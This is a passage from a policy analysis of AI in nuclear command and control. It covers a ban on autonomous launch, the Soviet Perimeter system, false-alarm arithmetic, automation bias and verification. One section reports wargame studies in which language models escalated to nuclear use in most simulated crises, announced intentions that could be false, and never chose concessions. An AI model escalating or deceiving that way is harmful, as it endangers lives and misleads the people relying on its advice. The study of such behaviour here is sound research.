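US Strategic Command's 2025 testimony, quoted by Mishra and Reiner, qualifies the critics' factual premise. It described opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture", whereas Shanahan saw no evidence in September of that year that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into NC3. Decision support is therefore closer than Shanahan suggests, which makes his concern about it more pressing.

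### What a narrow ban could still prevent

Supporters of a ban can accept most of this. Su and colleagues also complain about undefined terms, but still suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems as a goal governments could reach soon. They believe no such system is in operation, and want to act now because rules tend to lag behind technology. They say the ban might have to cover every platform that can carry both nuclear and conventional weapons, because a government could otherwise evade it by calling its system conventional.

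Shanahan also offers some support for a ban. He describes automated launch authority as "relatively easy to proscribe", and he expects states to become more likely to put AI directly into nuclear command if no agreement or norm discourages them.

The pressure to automate might grow if rivals' weapons and sensors improved, because a government that feared losing its leaders or its missiles in a first strike would have less time to respond. Automation could also appeal to a militarily weaker state as a way to make its threats more believable. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experimental work by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because humans have less control over them.

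Existing restraint may also depend on the state of the technology. Su and colleagues report that General Sergei Karakaev, who commands Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". He explained that AI was not yet fully studied even for some routine operations. He might say something different in ten years, but a Russian commitment to a ban would make that harder.

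Supporters of a ban still have to decide what it would cover. Russia is reportedly developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. A person would presumably order it to sea, but it might then travel a long way without human contact. A ban on autonomous launch would probably not affect Poseidon, but a ban on autonomous nuclear delivery systems might, which would give Russia a strong reason to refuse it. All five states could probably accept only a ban that requires none of them to give anything up.

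Even that version of the ban seems worth having. Saltini and Pan note that civilian nuclear regulators kept some fixed requirements after they adopted numerical targets, because they could not always define a measure of performance. Governments could likewise forbid autonomous launch and use other methods for warning and planning software. The more serious risk is that they would agree on the easy rule and go no further. They could reduce that risk by stating in the text that the ban does not deal with decision support.

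### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union faced this choice more than forty years ago. It built Perimeter, which Western writers often call the "Dead Hand", to ensure retaliation if an American strike killed the leadership. The system entered service in the mid-1980s. Its main component was a missile that carried a radio transmitter instead of a warhead and would broadcast launch orders to surviving missiles as it flew over the country. Karakaev told a Russian newspaper in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on duty.

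It is much less certain who would decide to fire Perimeter. Most of the detail comes from former Soviet officers and designers, above all Valery Yarynich, and reached Western readers through the analyst Bruce Blair and the journalist David Hoffman. In Yarynich's account, the leadership would switch the system on during a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and contact with the high command was lost, the decision would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. The designers had also considered a version without the officers, but it was rejected. Other accounts describe a system that could launch by itself. No public Russian document settles the question, and it is not publicly known how Russia has modernised Perimeter or whether the system uses any AI.

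If Yarynich was right, Perimeter kept a human in the loop, and a ban on autonomous launch would not have covered it. The officers would have had little information beyond the sensor readings and the silence on their communication lines, much like the leader in Lin's example. The temptation to automate is real, since a frightened government at least considered leaving people out of the launch decision. But it decided against this without any treaty, so the next government may also hold back for reasons other than a norm.

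Yarynich also argued that Perimeter was stabilising, because a leader who was sure of retaliation would feel less pressure to launch on an unconfirmed warning. Diplomats who wanted to ban every launcher armed in advance would have to answer that argument, since a false warning may be more likely to cause accidental war than a faulty retaliation system.

### How often would an alarm be right?

A human decision may offer little protection against a false warning, as a calculation with invented figures illustrates. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000. A sensor detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of days without an attack, or about once every three years.

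Over ten million days there would be 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms. Only 99 of the roughly 10,100 alarms, or about 1%, would therefore be real, even though the sensor seems very accurate.

Requiring a second sensor of the same quality to confirm an alarm greatly reduces false alarms if its errors are independent of the first one's. Both would report 98 of the 100 attacks, but they would raise a false alarm on the same day only about ten times. This is the reasoning behind the American rule of dual phenomenology. The rule loses its value if one AI model interprets the data from both sensors and makes the same mistake with each.

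| Arrangement | Attacks reported | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99 | 10,000 | About 1% |
| Two sensors with independent errors | 98 | 10 | About 91% |
| Two sensors that share 1 in 100 of their false alarms | 98 | 110 | About 47% |
| Two sensors that always err together | 99 | 10,000 | About 1% |

The third row may be the most worrying. Even if the two sensors shared only one false alarm in a hundred, an alarm from both would be wrong slightly more often than right, and engineers could easily miss such a small overlap in testing.

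The result also depends on the political situation. If the chance of an attack rose to 1 in 1,000 a day during a crisis, leaders would have better reason to believe an alarm from one sensor, but it would still be false about half the time.

Adding an officer does not change these odds if he sees only the model's conclusion. He cannot tell the 99 real alarms from the 10,000 false ones, so he can only trust all of them or none. A person helps by using knowledge that is not in the model. In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko system falsely reported American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack was unlikely to begin with so few missiles. Lin similarly argues that the training tape that caused the American false warning of 1979 would almost certainly have fooled an AI whose task was to combine sensor data. A realistic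 tape contains all the sensor data of a real attack.

None of the five states has promised that the person in the loop will have independent information. A government could do so in fairly simple terms, for example by promising that no single AI model will interpret both sources of a missile warning. It could still use AI on each source, and a tool such as Pathfinder could still display the combined results, as long as officers also had a separate check.

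### How people respond to a machine's advice

Even an officer with good information may ignore it and follow the software, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is a tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement. Both could be dangerous in a warning centre.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared the two tendencies in future army officers and the public. Participants tried to identify a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer, so the researchers could see when someone gave up a judgement because of the advice. The future officers were 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point, who completed the experiment in May 2025. The comparison group was 702 members of the public of similar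 age and education, from a nine-country survey.

The cadets were less prone to these distortions than the public and relied on the algorithm more appropriately. This is some evidence against the assumption that soldiers will simply follow a computer's advice. However, the cadets were volunteers earning a little course credit, the survey took about 12 minutes, and mistakes harmed nobody. Kahn and colleagues also cannot prove that military training caused the difference. An officer who had to confirm a missile attack in two minutes would face a much harder task.

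Kahn and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that people make more errors of automation bias when a system is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. Officers would be least likely to question warning software that had correctly identified every test launch for ten years. Kahn and colleagues give the USS Vincennes as a case of aversion to automation. In 1988 the American warship shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew, under extreme stress, rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian.

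### Language models in simulated crises

Other researchers have tested language models instead of people. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model also announced an intention, which could be false. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

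Both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts and posturing, in 95% of the games, without necessarily using the weapons. Claude reached tactical nuclear use in 86% of games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule caused the other two after GPT-5.2 had selected a severe option. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

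Deadlines seemed to make a large difference. GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in 17% of the games without a deadline and in all of the games with one. A planning tool that looked cautious in a relaxed test might therefore be much less cautious in a real nuclear crisis, when a leader may have only minutes to decide. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the story. There were also only 21 games, so a few unusual ones could change the percentages considerably.

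*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a larger and simpler test. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The team turned the scenarios into 9,514 questions by changing the country the model advised and adding sentences about the threat. Eight models answered each question five times. In the escalation scenarios, they chose among five responses, ranging from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons.

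The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these answers recommended threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

Nuclear use was therefore far rarer than in Payne's games. Part of the difference arises because Payne counted games instead of individual answers. A model with a 1.9% chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn would do so at least once in about a quarter of 15-turn games, which is still well below Payne's figures. His models also faced an opponent that could escalate against them over many turns, which probably explains much of the remaining difference.

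The most useful finding for decision support is that all five answers to an escalation question agreed only 43% of the time. Jensen and colleagues changed the order of the options each time and used a setting that allows random variation, so a government could probably get steadier answers. But an officer who asked such a tool only once during a crisis would not see how its answer might vary. Jensen and colleagues also cite a study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

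Earlier work had similar results. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes simulations of a 14-day crisis in which models chose from 27 preset actions and no model de-escalated over the course of a game.

These studies have little bearing on autonomous launch, because nobody is proposing to give a chatbot that authority. They also tested general-purpose models without human advisers, and warning systems use quite different software. Jensen and colleagues add that a fixed list of options can leave out answers a model would otherwise have given. The results are more relevant to a tool that drafts strike options. A leader would make the final choice, but the tool might have drafted different options if an officer had phrased the question another way.

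### Why software is hard to inspect

Lin thinks any international agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable". In earlier arms control, satellites could photograph missile silos and submarines under construction, but they can't see programmers writing software indoors. An inspector inside a command centre would have to read the code that was running, and a determined government could disguise the code's purpose or replace it after the inspector left.

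Even if a government disclosed everything about a machine-learning system, its rival might still not know how the system would behave. In practice no government would disclose that much, because a rival who studied the code could look for ways to attack the system.

A ban on autonomous launch might be slightly easier to check than a limit on decision support, because launch keys, locks and crews are physical. Foreign observers could watch an exercise in which two officers had to act before a missile could fire. This might increase confidence, but it would prove very little, because the observers could not rule out a second circuit that bypassed the officers. The P5 are unlikely to allow such a visit at present.

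However, the lack of proof may matter less for this ban than Lin's argument suggests. He is mainly concerned with AI that helps one country destroy another's nuclear forces, where a state that cheated could gain a real advantage. By contrast, a secret automatic launcher deters nobody, because an enemy has to know about it to fear it. A government that wanted the credibility of automation would have to announce the system, and so break the ban publicly.

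The Soviet Union kept its Perimeter launch system secret, apparently because it was partly meant to reassure Soviet leaders, which a secret system can do. A state might therefore break a ban in secret for the same reason. Even so, other countries would lose little by complying while one state cheated. They would face a greater risk of accident, but they would face it without a ban too.

### What governments could exchange instead

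If governments cannot inspect each other's software, they can still exchange information about how they use it, most simply by publishing their doctrine. Su and colleagues suggest that each state declare how it integrates AI and keeps that use safe. A useful declaration would cover questions that the present pledges leave open, such as whether a person must act at the moment of launch and whether the same model interprets both sources of a warning.

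Lin's criteria for lower-risk uses could help governments decide what to put in such a declaration. He writes that a use of AI is safer if mistakes have small consequences, if companies already do something similar, and if people have time to review the output and can check it against a clear right answer. It also helps if the rest of the system can work without the AI and the damage can be limited when it fails. Software that predicts when a part will wear out meets most of these conditions, while a tool that drafts strike options in two minutes meets few.

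The First Committee is well suited to asking for declarations, since all nine nuclear-armed states are present and resolution 80/23 already makes a similar request of five of them. The P5 Process, which meets in private, would be a better place to discuss what the declarations mean.

States could also compare their testing methods. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* proposes a common American method that could serve as a starting point. Testers would measure how often a model invents facts when it handles realistic data. They would also test it with operators who were tired, distracted or under pressure, and attack the system to see how the software and its users reacted. The P5 could exchange the list of tests without revealing the results. Su and colleagues note that nuclear-armed states have cooperated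 before on permissive action links, which also concern the safety of weapons that each side wants to keep.

An expert group in the P5 Process could do this work, and the US–China dialogue might do it sooner, because officials there already expect to compare tests of advanced models. The First Committee is a poor place for the technical details, but it could commission a study of which risks states consider most serious, as Su and colleagues also propose. India and Pakistan could contribute to the study without joining a P5 discussion.

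Notification would help after something had gone wrong. Su and colleagues recommend direct lines between pairs of states, particularly India and Pakistan, for incidents involving AI. They also see models in two agreements between Washington and Moscow, the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea and the 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities. Both set rules for behaviour instead of limiting weapons. Under a similar agreement, a state might have to warn its rival if one of its autonomous vessels malfunctioned near the rival's missile submarines. Two governments could negotiate this by themselves. The P5 Process could then agree on a common message format, so that Chinese and French duty officers would understand a report in the same way.

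Failure thresholds, such as Saltini and Pan's limit on the yearly risk of an accidental launch, are the most ambitious proposal. Other countries could not check a state's estimate of its own risk, and the calculation can easily go wrong. In the false-alarm example, an engineer who assumed that two sensors were independent would report a 91% chance that an alarm was real when the true figure might be 1%. The P5 would do better to start by comparing how they calculate the risk and what they assume about shared errors, and could leave the limit until later.

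| Measure | Where it could start | Role of the other venue | What would stay unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on autonomous launch | P5 Process, as a joint declaration | First Committee could extend it to all nuclear-armed states | Whether a hidden system exists |
| Published doctrine | First Committee, as a request | P5 Process could discuss the answers | Whether practice matches the text |
| Exchange of test standards | P5 expert group or US–China dialogue | First Committee could commission a study of the risks | Whether each state runs the tests |
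| Notification of incidents | Pairs of states | P5 Process could agree a format; First Committee could endorse it | Whether a state reports every incident |
| Failure thresholds | US–China talks, then P5 Process | First Committee could ask states to publish their methods | Whether the calculated risk is right |

Su and colleagues also raise the possibility of a Security Council declaration to reinforce the national ones. The five permanent members hold vetoes, so they would all have to accept it first. Some of the other measures do not require their agreement. For example, any of the nine nuclear-armed states could publish, on its own, whether its two sources of missile warning rely on the same AI model. Even a rival that doubted the answer would then know what to ask about.
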